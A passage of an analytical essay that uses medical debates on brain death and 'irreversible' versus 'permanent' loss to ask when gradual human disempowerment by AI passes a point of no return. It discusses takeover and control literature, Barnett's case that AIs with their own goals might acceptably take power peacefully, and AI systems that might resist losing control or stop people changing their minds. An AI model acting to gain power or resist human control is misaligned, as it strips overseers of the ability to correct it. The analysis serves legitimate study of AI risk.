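In 1979 the physician Paul Byrne and two co-authors objected to brain death, arguing that a brain can stop functioning, even irreversibly, without being destroyed. They concluded that loss of function is not enough for death. Byrne (2017) restates the view, writing that death involves disintegration and decay as well as an absence of functioning. He points out that people declared brain-dead still respond to infection with fever.

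One attraction of this view is that destruction is a fact about the present, whereas calling a loss of function irreversible is partly a forecast. But the standard is very demanding. The strictest writers on death accept only putrefaction as a sure sign of it, and a hospital that waited for putrefaction could transplant almost no organs.

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed a different structural account in 1992, which he restates in *Information-Theoretic Death*. He holds that a person is dead only when the brain structures that encode memory and personality are so disrupted that nobody could recover them even in principle. He compares the brain to a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. The computer stops working at once, but its contents remain in the pattern on the disk, and someone could recover them with enough effort. On this account, someone who has a heart attack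 and is then cremated is dead, but someone whose heart stopped an hour ago probably isn't, because synapses remain identifiable for several hours.

Merkle developed the idea to defend cryonics, the practice of freezing people in the hope that future medicine can revive them. He acknowledges that his criterion relies on current theories about the limits of technology and would need revising if those theories changed.

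The accounts reach different verdicts on the same two patients:

| Account | What a person must lose to be dead | Brain-dead patient on a ventilator | Patient who breathes unaided but can never regain awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-brain | All functions of the brain | Dead | Alive |
| Brainstem | The capacities for consciousness and unaided breathing | Dead | Alive |
| Higher-brain | The capacity for consciousness | Dead | Dead |
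| Circulatory | Circulation and breathing | Alive | Alive |
| Information-theoretic | The structures that encode memory and personality | Depends on the damage | Depends on the damage |

### The Roman Senate and the Polish state

On a structural account, people would still have control as long as elections, courts and property titles stood. This evidence is easy to check, but it can mislead. The Roman Senate went on meeting for centuries after emperors had taken over the decisions that mattered. In the presidential commission's terms, it still had plenty of activity but had lost its main function. Similarly, an election with a 90% turnout would not show that people still had control if the winners signed whatever the AI systems drafted.

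Poland is close to the opposite case. By 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided all its territory and abolished its state, and a fully independent Poland returned only in 1918. Poles lost their central institutions and the power to steer their country, but kept their language and a memory of governing themselves. So institutions can survive a loss of control, as they did in Rome, and people can regain control after their institutions have been destroyed.

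Merkle's account fits Poland well, because its test is whether enough survives to rebuild from. In the country with the automated tax office, the statutes, case files, manuals and whatever former officials remember might survive. If the last of those officials died before anyone had written down what they knew, the country would lose part of what it needed to recover, though nothing would look different that day.

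Calling recovery possible "in principle" leaves open who could achieve it, how and by when. A perfect archive of how people once governed themselves is of little use to a population that cannot act on it. Polish uprisings in 1830 and 1863 failed, and independence came only after war and revolution had broken the three empires that had partitioned Poland. For Poles acting alone, recovery may have been out of reach for much of that time, although on an information-theoretic account the nation never died.

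### Control as setting and achieving goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (by Chin, Chiodo, Müller and Snell) gives a detailed functional account of control, in which setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them counts as control only if the outcome is not a foregone conclusion. This excludes wanting the sun to rise, which would happen anyway, and winning a lottery once, which is not reliable. The condition about foregone conclusions matters for gradual disempowerment because if AI systems would make a country rich whatever its people decided, those people would not control their wealth.

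Chin and colleagues set out four requirements, drawing partly on cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves:

1. People must be able to set goals, and to reset them when they fail or are no longer worth pursuing.
2. They need a working control loop. They have to sense what is going on, decide what to do and intervene, and then look again to see what has changed.
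3. They need "requisite variety", which is enough capacity to deal with whatever might get in the way. A heater that cannot keep a room warm in a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year.
4. The goals of the parts must be aligned with the goals of the whole wherever the two meet. A delivery company needs its drivers to want to arrive on time, but it doesn't matter to the company if they also want to learn the guitar.

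If any of the four fails, people lose at least some control. The third can fail without people becoming weaker, because the environment may become harder to deal with. For example, a court that could examine every piece of evidence in 2020 may be unable to do so once it receives large numbers of AI-generated fakes.

Control on this account is relative to who has it and at what level. A delivery company can control whether parcels arrive without controlling how each driver steers. Handing a task to AI therefore gives up control at one level but may preserve or even improve it at a higher one. Managers who dictate every step to skilled staff often get worse results than managers who leave them some freedom.

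Chin and colleagues also express the idea as a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which is "yes" if *g* is a plausible goal and system *s* can reliably achieve it. People are in control of a particular goal *g* if *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes" for some system *s* available to them. They are in control in general if they only ever choose goals and systems for which the function is "yes".

The general version can miss a loss of control when people narrow their goals. A society that gave up on deciding its taxes, laws and defence, and set goals only for its parks and public holidays, would still get a "yes" every time. Chin and colleagues do count it as a loss when people can no longer set goals in some domain, or swap productive goals for unproductive ones, but someone has to remember the old goals to notice this. It is safer to fix *g* in advance and ask whether people are still in control of it.

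A more basic objection is that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it. Some social theorists argue that people cannot command a political system from outside and can only disturb it and see how it responds. Chin and colleagues agree that absolute control is impossible. But the theorists also recommend shaping the conditions in which a system operates, and Chin and colleagues would call this control if it let people reliably reach their goals. This seems right. No government has ever fully controlled its economy, but a government that can end a bank run has more control than one that can't.

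### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

The functional account explains how control fails but gives less detail about what the failure would be like for the people affected. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. The paper mainly concerns AI systems that actively seize power, but the three forms also help to describe a slow decline.

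Domination means that others have illegitimate power over you. Power over people does not always disempower them. In Bales's example, an honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Power is more plausibly illegitimate if whoever holds it could ignore your interests or act against them. Some philosophers think that possibility alone is enough for domination, even if nobody ever acts on it.

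Incapacitation means that humans can no longer build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing things that seem worthwhile. Disenfranchisement means that humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation.

Institutions can still stand after people have lost the power to steer them. In the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people may be disenfranchised while living very well. In absolute disempowerment, they are also incapacitated. Domination is harder to identify in a gradual decline, because every AI system might still be doing what its operator asked. Bales himself thinks the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting it is speculative.

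### Voters, engineers and a ruling few

Suppose a country's voters approve every law that an AI system recommends. The country's institutions still stand, so on a structural account the voters have not lost control. On a functional account, their approval alone doesn't show whether they have lost control, since a patient who always follows a good doctor's advice still controls her treatment. The answer depends on whether voters would notice a bad recommendation and whether rejecting it would have any effect.

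We may learn little about this from their voting record. Suppose one recommendation in 100 is bad, and voters would spot and reject half of the bad ones. Even these voters, who are paying some attention, would have about a 61% chance of approving 100 recommendations in a row. Voters who rely on AI systems for all their information would produce the same record, though they may have lost the sensing part of the control loop. If AI systems shaped what voters wanted and the votes still counted, Bales would not strictly call it disenfranchisement, but he thinks it raises similar problems.

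Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do, and hold that effective variety has to match the environment. A heater that could warm a room will still leave it cold if someone has set it never to exceed half power. Similarly, if AI systems run a country's power grid and its engineers could run it but never do, the engineers' ability would count as intrinsic variety but not as effective variety.

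If people rule out ever intervening in the grid, they have already lost some control over it. But that doesn't put them past a point of no return, because they could change the rule. Intrinsic variety matters more for judging whether they have passed that point, just as the sleeper's capacity for consciousness matters more than whether he is awake. The capacity must be real, however. If the engineers would need three weeks of retraining and the hospitals have four days of generator fuel, the engineers can't take over the grid in an emergency, even if they are certified to run it.

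In a third country, a thousand people own the AI systems and make all the important decisions. Bales's definition of disenfranchisement covers humanity as a species, so even one human dictator would be enough to avoid it. Humanity therefore still has control here in Bales's sense, but saying so would be very misleading, because only the thousand can set and achieve goals for the country. Everyone else has lost that ability and is probably subject to domination, though by humans rather than AI. The two groups also have different points of no return. The thousand could still choose to restore democracy long after the rest of the population had lost any means of forcing them to.

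### Delegation that people endorse

The hardest case is a society that hands its decisions to AI and is pleased with the results. The online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues for this on the grounds that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that AI that shared their goals might handle complex problems much better. By this argument, handing over decisions could increase people's effective control, and refusing could be a grave mistake.

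This is consistent with the functional account as long as people can take the decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the current systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Similarly, Bales's coach is not a tyrant, partly because the players can leave.

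The AI researcher Matthew Barnett went further in an online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He argued that even if people might lose power for good, this could be acceptable if it happened peacefully. He compared it to the Industrial Revolution, when aristocrats lost influence but did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. AIs with their own goals could likewise trade with humans to the benefit of both. The AIs might also have interests that matter morally, in which case people should let them grow up and pursue their own aims, as parents do with children.

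Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what humans could offer in trade once machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that people would still own land, businesses and investments, and could live off them as retirees do. He said the law would protect them, as it protects any individual today from the far greater combined power of everyone else. Turner doubted that such laws could bind superintelligent AIs, arguing that chimpanzees could not have set up a legal system to keep humans out of their forests. He added that AIs would probably manage capital better than people and might end up owning all of it.

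An example with invented numbers illustrates the point about capital. Suppose humans own 90% of all wealth and AIs own the rest, and that after spending, human wealth grows by 2% a year and AI wealth by 6%. AIs would own half of the total after 57 years. After about 177 years, humans would own only 1%, but they would be 33 times as rich as at the start. In this example, Turner is right about the human share of wealth, and Barnett may be right about the standard of living. The remaining question is whether AIs that owned 99% of all wealth would continue to respect humans' property rights.

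The precedent of the aristocracy is less reassuring than Barnett suggests. British aristocrats mostly kept their estates, but Russian aristocrats lost their land after 1917, and many lost their lives. Barnett could fairly reply that he was defending only a peaceful and lawful transition, but a group that has lost its power can't do much to keep the transition peaceful. The comparison with individuals is also weaker than it looks, because the people who enforce the law today need its protection themselves.

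Barnett's argument addresses only whether the loss would be bad. A generation could knowingly give up the power to reverse its decision and be happy with what it got in exchange. It would still have passed a point of no return, because its grandchildren could not undo the choice if they disagreed with it.

### A society has no brain

The medical accounts cannot simply be applied to a society. *Defining Death: Beyond Biology* (Lizza, 2018) lists among the assumptions behind the standard biological view of death that only organisms can die, so that talk of the death of a culture is a metaphor. Lizza criticizes this view, but anyone who holds it will think that no conclusion about brains could settle when a society has lost control.

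The more practical difficulty is that a society has no single organ whose loss ends it. All three accounts of brain death rely on the brain being irreplaceable, but a society can replace a lost parliament, currency or capital city. Belgium took 541 days to form a government after its 2010 election, and a caretaker government ran the country in the meantime. A society also has no outside doctor, because the people who would have to restore control are part of the society that has lost it.

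A less common medical view, that life depends on the brain, heart and lungs working together, fits somewhat better. On this view, if any one of them fails, the other two cannot keep working without artificial support. Kulveit and colleagues describe the economy, the state and culture as interdependent in a similar way. But a state can make up for a failing economy for years, for instance by borrowing, whereas lungs cannot do the heart's work even briefly.

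Chiong, whose 2005 argument Omelianchuk and DeGrazia discuss, doubts that death can have a strict definition. Unconsciousness, the absence of breathing and heartbeat, the loss of integration and physical decay all count towards death, but there may be no fixed set that every death must include. Chiong adds that some features are more central than others. Consciousness may be enough by itself to make something alive, but complex organisation is not, since some robots have it.

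Control could be a cluster of this kind, made up of working elections, independent courts, skilled engineers, widely held property and so on. If so, the best candidate for its central feature is the ability to reset goals and have the new ones take effect. A society with this ability can reform a captured court or train new engineers. If it loses the ability, it may still have excellent courts and engineers, but only for as long as the goals of its AI systems happen to require them.

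## Irreversible and permanent: what cannot and what will not be undone

A society that has lost the ability to reset its goals may be unable to regain it, or may be able to but never do so. A historian a century later might see the same outcome either way, but people living at the time would have much more reason to keep trying in the second case. Medicine calls a loss irreversible if no available means can undo it, and permanent if it will not reverse by itself and nobody will reverse it.

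### Five minutes without a pulse

The distinction matters most for organ donors whose hearts have stopped. Unlike brain-dead donors, these patients die after doctors withdraw life support. *When are you dead enough to be a donor?* (den Hartogh, 2019) reports that their share of all donors is growing in many countries. *Donation after cardiocirculatory death* (Joffe, Carcillo and colleagues, 2011) describes the usual procedure. The patient or family decides to end life support and agrees to donation. If circulation then stops within an hour or two, doctors wait another two to ten minutes, most often five, and declare death. Surgeons start removing the organs immediately, because organs deteriorate quickly without blood.

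Under the dead donor rule, surgeons may not take vital organs from anyone who is still alive. The philosopher Don Marquis asked in *Are DCD Donors Dead?* (2010) whether surgeons can act soon enough to save the organs but late enough to obey the rule in donation after circulatory death (DCD). The Uniform Determination of Death Act requires that circulation and breathing have stopped irreversibly. Resuscitation might still work on some donors five minutes after their circulation stops, but nobody attempts it because the patient or family has refused it. In Bernat's terms, the donor's circulation has stopped permanently but not yet irreversibly.

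Doctors handle many ordinary deaths the same way. When a terminally ill patient with a do-not-resuscitate order stops breathing, nobody checks whether resuscitation would have worked. Bernat notes that proving it impossible would mean trying it and failing, perhaps even with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In a few cases, ECMO kept patients alive for several days until their hearts started again. The Act's drafters apparently never meant to require such proof. Alexander Capron, who directed the presidential commission's staff, told Bernat that they had used "irreversible" and "permanent" interchangeably and had meant "permanent".

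"Cannot" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a patient whose circulation could be restored with an ECMO machine. Doctors might say they cannot reverse the patient's condition because the hospital has no such machine, because the patient has forbidden its use, or because they know it would not change the outcome.

### Cole's three readings and Tomlinson's reply

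The philosopher David Cole thought that the definition of death should not include irreversibility at all. In 1992, Cole, in *The reversibility of death*, argued that the word is ambiguous, that it has unacceptable consequences on any plausible reading, and that the ordinary concept of death does not require it. Fortunato (2013), in *"Irreversibility" and the Modern Understanding of Death*, lists the three readings that Cole distinguished:

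1. It is logically impossible to restore the function, now or in the future.
2. Nobody can restore it with present technology and skills.
3. Somebody has made a morally defensible decision not to restore it, though it may be possible to do so.

The first reading is so strict that doctors could never confirm a death, since nobody knows what medicine will be able to do in 500 years. Under the second, a person whose heart stopped in 1900 could have been dead even though a modern hospital would revive someone in the same condition. Under the third, whether a person is dead depends on a decision.

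Cole objected that the medical definitions depended on this ambiguity. Doctors can be certain that a loss is irreversible in a weak sense, for instance because they know that nobody will attempt resuscitation. But they would be free of any duty to help only if the loss were irreversible in a strong sense, meaning that nothing could reverse it. In Cole's view, the definitions combined the certainty of the weak sense with the release from duty that only the strong sense justifies.

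Cole returned to the subject in *Statutory Definitions of Death and the Management of Terminally Ill Patients* (1993), which concerns a Pittsburgh organ donation protocol under which doctors declared patients dead while deliberately withholding treatment that might have revived them. He concluded that doctors following the protocol could be accused of cutting up living people on legal grounds but not on moral ones, because the law's definition of death was too demanding.

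Tom Tomlinson replied that Cole gave far too much weight to bare logical possibility. As Fortunato recounts, Tomlinson said that anyone who reasoned this way should be afraid to turn on a light, in case the switch was wired to somebody's bathtub. He proposed keeping the word "irreversible" and defining it to mean that the possibility of reversal is not ethically significant. For example, reviving a donor who has refused resuscitation would be wrong, so the donor's death is irreversible in this sense once the heart stops.

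Tomlinson is surely right about the light switch. But his definition requires us to decide what doctors ought to do before we can say whether a patient is dead, and people usually want to know whether the patient is dead in order to decide that. Parent and Turi (2020), in *Death's Troubled Relationship With the Law*, acknowledge a similar worry about the word "permanent", though they want the law to adopt it. Doctors might say that a patient is dead because treatment won't help, and that treatment won't help because the patient is dead. Parent and Turi think doctors can avoid this circle if they have good evidence of what the withheld treatment would have achieved.

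### Can a prediction settle whether someone is dead?

In *How the distinction between "irreversible" and "permanent" illuminates circulatory-respiratory death determination* (2010), Bernat defends the use of permanence as a "perfect surrogate indicator" for irreversibility, without claiming that the two are the same. Once circulation will not restart by itself and nobody will restart it, the loss soon becomes irreversible, so waiting longer would make no difference to the donor.

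Marquis objected with a story, which Joffe and colleagues quote. Joe has a heart attack in front of Fred, a doctor and his rival. Fred could resuscitate him but refuses, so Joe's circulation stops permanently. If a permanent stop is enough for death, then Joe was dead as soon as he collapsed and Fred did nothing wrong, because nobody has a duty to resuscitate a corpse.

A defender of donation could answer that donors, unlike Joe, have refused resuscitation. Marquis replied that a stopped circulation can be reversible even if it would be wrong to reverse it, just as fine china is fragile even if it would be wrong to break it. The physician Robert Truog made a related point, that the permanence standard can classify patients in exactly the same physical state differently. If one is a donor, another is receiving resuscitation, and the third was about to become a donor when the parents changed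 their minds, only the first is dead by that standard.

Den Hartogh imagines a patient with a spinal cord injury whose doctor intends to keep him sedated indefinitely. If the doctor gets the dose wrong, the patient might wake up and ask whether he is dead. Saying yes would be absurd. Similarly, a drowning man is not dead just because nobody will swim out to save him. Joffe and colleagues conclude that doctors who rely on permanence confuse a prognosis of death with a diagnosis.

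Bernat concedes part of this in *The Debate over Death Determination in DCD*, his reply to Marquis. He agrees that, strictly speaking, donors are not "unequivocally dead" until the loss is irreversible. But doctors routinely declare death when it is permanent, and the Act tells them to follow accepted medical standards. This is a reasonable defence of the practice, but it depends on the gap between the two being short and on the outcome being nearly certain. (Whether hearts sometimes restart unaided is an empirical question about the test.)

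*Death, unity, and the brain* raises the further concern that the permanence test is in a sense self-fulfilling, because withholding treatment reduces the chance that circulation will return.

Den Hartogh's definition of irreversibility seems to be the best in this debate. A loss is irreversible if, given the patient's actual condition and the available technology, reversing it would contradict the laws of nature. Doctors can be mistaken about whether a loss is irreversible, and how sure they must be before acting is a separate question. He thinks donation can satisfy this standard if the relevant losses are consciousness and the ability to breathe unaided. A ventilator might make a donor's chest move again, but it would not restore the ability to breathe without one.

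### The attempt to rewrite the Act

American lawyers tried to settle the matter in 2023. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (2023), a draft for discussion, contained two versions of the definition, of which each state would adopt one:

- Option 1 kept the existing requirement of an irreversible stop in circulation and breathing, or in all functions of the entire brain.
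- Option 2 required a permanent stop in circulation and breathing, or else a permanent coma together with permanent loss of unaided breathing and of the brainstem reflexes.

Option 2 therefore replaced "irreversible" with "permanent" and also dropped the requirement that every function of the brain have stopped. Anyone who wanted only one of these changes had no option to support.

*Physicians Suggest Small But Important Update to Standards for Determining Death* (Springston, 2023) reports that the American College of Physicians wanted a standard that matched neither version, with "permanent" for circulation and "irreversible" for the brain. Severe cold and some drugs can cause a loss of brain function that doctors can reverse. The college feared that doctors might declare such a patient dead if the loss only had to be permanent. It also said that the need for organs should not determine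 the criteria for death.

Other critics objected to "permanent" altogether. In *Valuing the Voiceless*, Gaisser (2025) argues that it sets a lower standard than "irreversible", because a doctor or relative can satisfy it by choosing to stop treatment. The doctor's or relative's opinion of whether a disabled person's life is worth living could then affect whether that person counts as dead.

The commission suspended the project in late September 2023. The neurologist Ariane Lewis had reviewed the comments of 41 organisations, and NYU Langone Health reported that 34 of them favoured some revision. But they disagreed about what the revision should say, and medical organisations and patient groups were especially far apart. Fitzsimmons, Drabiak and Shetty (2025) described the pause as indefinite in *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis*, and it appears to have continued into 2026.

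In 2023, the American Academy of Neurology replaced "irreversible" with "permanent" in its guideline on brain death. Fitzsimmons and colleagues object that a professional body cannot change the law this way. American doctors may therefore be following a guideline that requires only that brain function will not return, even though state laws require that it cannot.

### Pig brains and restarted circulation

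Keeping the word "irreversible" would not stop the boundary from moving either, because what doctors can reverse depends on their technology. *The problematic role of 'irreversibility' in the definition of death*, by Hershenov, explains why technology is hard to leave out of the definition. If a loss counted as irreversible whenever the body could not restart itself, the patients whom hospitals resuscitate every hour would count as having died and come back to life.

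An experiment published in 2019 showed how far the boundary might move. Zvonimir Vrselja and colleagues at Yale obtained 32 brains from pigs slaughtered for food. Four hours after death, they connected some of them to a system called BrainEx, which pumped an oxygen-carrying blood substitute through the vessels at body temperature. They continued for six hours and compared these brains with others that received a control fluid or nothing.

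The brains on BrainEx kept more of their structure and had fewer dying cells than the other brains, which continued to deteriorate. They consumed oxygen and glucose, their blood vessels widened in response to a drug, and their immune cells reacted to a substance that causes inflammation. Neurons in slices of the treated tissue could still produce electrical signals.

Vrselja and colleagues found none of the coordinated, brain-wide electrical activity that goes with awareness. In the presidential commission's terms, they had restored the brain's activities but not its functions. But the fluid contained a drug that keeps neurons from firing, and the researchers had anaesthetics ready in case signs of awareness appeared. The experiment showed that many brain cells remain recoverable for much longer than scientists had assumed, but it didn't test whether awareness could return.

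*Brain death debates* distinguishes absolute irreversibility, which no present or future technology could overcome, from relative irreversibility, which holds in some circumstances but not in others. It adds that nobody yet knows whether there are absolute limits, or where they are. Brain–computer interfaces, for instance, might one day replace functions lost to brain damage.

Surgeons already restart circulation in some donors after doctors declare them dead. In a technique called normothermic regional perfusion, they block the arteries to the brain, then pump warm, oxygenated blood to the organs to keep them in better condition for transplant. If the pump supplies the chest as well as the abdomen, the heart often begins to beat again inside the donor's body.

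The American College of Physicians called for a pause in this practice in 2021. It argued that restarting the circulation undoes the condition on which doctors based the declaration of death, and that blocking the arteries then causes brain death. Supporters reply that the donor's brain never receives blood again, so the loss that matters is permanent.

This dispute weakens one of Bernat's earlier arguments. Some critics had said that if a donor's heart beats again in another person, the donor's loss of heart function cannot have been irreversible. Bernat answered that death depends on the donor's circulation, which never returned. But in regional perfusion, doctors restore circulation in the donor's own body. Anyone who maintains that the donor was already dead must then say that only circulation to the brain counts, which amounts to choosing the brain as the basic criterion of death.

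Den Hartogh considers a similar use of ECMO in which oxygen also reaches the brain. Doctors usually wait because the brain is being starved of oxygen during that time, so this use of ECMO makes waiting much less useful. He thinks the donor has probably still irreversibly lost consciousness and the ability to breathe unaided, but that doctors can be less sure of this, which may be a good reason to prohibit the technique.

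### Four ways of not regaining control

A society that has lost control to AI might be in any of four states:

| State of the society | Medical counterpart | Would a serious attempt to regain control succeed? | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No present or future means could restore control | A cremated body | No | Irreversible in the absolute sense |
| No existing means could restore control | A cardiac arrest before anyone knew how to restart a heart | Not now, but perhaps later | Irreversible relative to present means |
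| Existing means could restore control, but nobody will use them | Joe, whom Fred leaves to die | Yes | Permanent, if the prediction is right |
| People no longer want control back | A donor who has refused resuscitation | Only if the means still exist | Depends on the means |

Human extinction would make the loss of control irreversible, since nobody would be left to regain it. Other examples are hard to identify with confidence, because that would require knowing the limits of all future technology. When researchers call gradual disempowerment irreversible, they can usually hope to show only that no existing means would reverse it.

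Unwillingness alone does not make a loss irreversible. Suppose ten governments could restore human control if they all switched off certain AI systems, but each refuses because it expects the others to cheat. The loss is at most permanent for the group, which could reverse it, but irreversible for any one government acting alone, because nothing it can do would be enough. So when "nobody will" do something, it may also be true that some actors cannot, which can be checked by asking what would happen if a particular actor tried. The distinction between soft and hard points of no return raises the same question.

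*R*(*t*) is the chance that the best plan would succeed if the actor adopted it. Ten governments that could succeed by acting together have therefore not passed their collective point of no return, however unwilling they are to adopt the plan.

Doctors can treat a permanent loss as irreversible because it becomes irreversible so soon afterwards. In the imaginary country with the automated tax and welfare offices, the government could restore control at any time between 2030 and 2038. Suppose that each year a government willing to do so has a 10% chance of taking office. Over eight years, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. Assuming that a willing government would succeed, an expert who declared the loss permanent in 2030 would be more likely to be wrong than right.

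Declaring the loss irreversible too early could also make it irreversible. If a minister announced in 2031 that human administration was gone for good, retired officials might let their skills lapse and opposition parties might drop the subject, which would make the announcement true by 2038. Cole's complaint about doctors applies to the minister too, who would be using evidence that nobody will act as an excuse for not acting.

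Unlike the others, the fourth state concerns what people want, so it can occur together with any of them. A population might be content with its AI systems whether or not it could replace them. If it couldn't, people might never find out, because nobody would try. If AI systems could prevent people from ever changing their minds, people's contentment would help make the loss irreversible.

Whether a contented society has lost anything of value is a separate question from whether it has passed the point of no return, as it was in Barnett's argument for a peaceful handover. Similarly, a donor's refusal of treatment can make it right to let the donor die, but it doesn't mean the donor is already dead.

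### Would better technology help?

Medical progress has mostly made more conditions reversible. Ventilators, defibrillators and ECMO now save patients whom earlier doctors would have had to give up. This might suggest that a society unable to regain control of AI with present technology should wait for better tools.

Capable AI could help by teaching former officials their old jobs in months, reconstructing procedures that nobody had written down, or checking the decisions of other AI systems, as the second system did in the imaginary country.

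But advances in AI could strengthen the systems that people are trying to control as well as the tools for controlling them, whereas better defibrillators do not make a stopped heart harder to restart. The outcome depends on which improves faster. Suppose officials have AI tools that can check twice as many automated decisions as need checking. If the tools' capacity grows by 30% a year and the number of decisions that need checking grows by 50%, the officials will fall behind after about five years, even though their tools will by then have more than three times their original capacity. If the two growth rates were reversed, the officials' spare capacity would grow every year.

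This could happen even if the AI systems were not hostile. A company that profits from running a welfare system could use better AI to make the system more complicated, lobby against competitors and win lawsuits. If the AI systems did resist, people might need help from equally capable systems, which they could be no more certain of controlling.

It also matters who has the technology. Fortunato compares a cardiac arrest on an uninhabited island with one in front of a hospital. The patients may be in the same condition, but only the second has access to treatment. If three companies own the best tools for regaining control, most governments will be more like the patient on the island, unless the companies agree to help.

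Even when the tools work, they may restore less than people wanted. Den Hartogh distinguishes breathing from the ability to breathe unaided. If a country can govern itself only with continuous help from AI, better AI has restored its control in the way a ventilator restores breathing. That may be acceptable if people can replace the AI when they need to, but it does not satisfy a requirement that they be able to manage without it.

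This makes the point of no return harder to date. A society with no existing means of recovery has not necessarily passed it, because a later invention could raise *R*(*t*) above the required probability again. Large-scale carbon removal postponed the climate deadlines in a similar way. But carbon dioxide cannot resist its own removal, as an AI system might resist losing control, and the researchers could describe the technology they were adding. A government hoping that some future AI will restore its control would have to estimate how likely it is that someone will build it, that it will be trustworthy, and that the people then in power will allow its use. If the government gave each condition an even chance, assuming the earlier ones were met, the chance of all three would be one in eight.

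## What could keep lost control from being regained

Societies recover from many kinds of loss, but five obstacles could plausibly keep people from regaining control over AI. People might lose the skills they need to take over from AI, or depend on it so heavily that switching it off would be a disaster. They might lose their leverage once states and companies no longer need them as workers, soldiers or taxpayers. AI systems might enforce institutions or values that nobody can change. Finally, people might stop wanting control back.

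The evidence is much stronger for some of these obstacles than for others. Researchers have measured deskilling in doctors, but support for the idea that AI-enforced institutions would be an obstacle comes almost entirely from arguments about technology that does not exist yet.

### Lost skill

When AI takes over a task, people practise it less, and employers who expect further automation train fewer newcomers. As experts retire, eventually nobody is left who can do the work, teach it or tell whether the AI is doing it well. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human expertise takes years to build and cannot be copied, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. A bank might therefore replace 1,000 analysts with AI in a month but need ten years to train that many again.

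The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their examinations prevent more cancers. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, the clinics switched the AI on or off depending on the date of the examination.

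The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before clinics introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the system. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. With the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3%, still below the original unaided rate, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest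 that the doctors came to rely on the AI's prompts and were less motivated and focused without them.

This observational study had no comparison group of clinics that never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each patient, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of their searching.

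Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers that gap important and suspects that the two groups of patients still differed in ways the adjustment missed. The biggest drops were at the two clinics with the highest initial rates, which may have been partly due to luck. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination hardly changed.

Three months is also a very short time to lose a skill built over 28 years. If the AI did cause the drop, the doctors had probably become less attentive rather than less able, and attention should be much easier to regain than skill.

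A Norwegian trial tested what happens after doctors stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often each doctor found a growth at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
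|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group's performance. Six doctors found growths less often at the end, five more often and two about as often. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when their unaided performance was measured.

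That is possible, but the trial did not show that skill was lost and then regained. It never measured unaided performance during the AI phase, so there may have been no loss to reverse. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI and may have paid little attention to it. Some less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, which makes a small change hard to detect.

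Other evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling, the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a journal editorial, cited as reassuring a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall after AI was introduced. But that study lasted three years, long enough that ordinary practice could have improved the doctors' skills and hidden any harm. Scientific American reported a survey in which 77% of American physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but this does not show whether the worry is justified.

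The best objection to treating lost skill as an obstacle is that people can relearn it. In the 2000s, the US nuclear weapons programme discovered that it no longer knew how to make a warhead material called Fogbank. It had kept few records, and most of the staff who had made the material in the 1980s had left. The programme made it again after years of delay. Lost skill alone therefore seems more likely to slow recovery than to prevent it, unless people need the skill urgently or have nobody and nothing left to learn it from.

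### Dependence on AI

A company usually keeps its old procedures for a while after it automates a task. Then it closes the office, throws away the paper forms and lets the staff go, because maintaining two systems is expensive. Other organisations start to rely on the automated service and drop their own alternatives. Eventually, switching the AI off would stop wages, medicine or food from reaching people, and even those who thought the system was serving them badly would have good reason to leave it on.

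Kulveit and colleagues identify two pressures that could speed this up. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for human workers but face few comparable costs for AI, so they may automate even where AI is no better. AI systems may also work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow, which makes it harder to find out what would break if the systems were removed.

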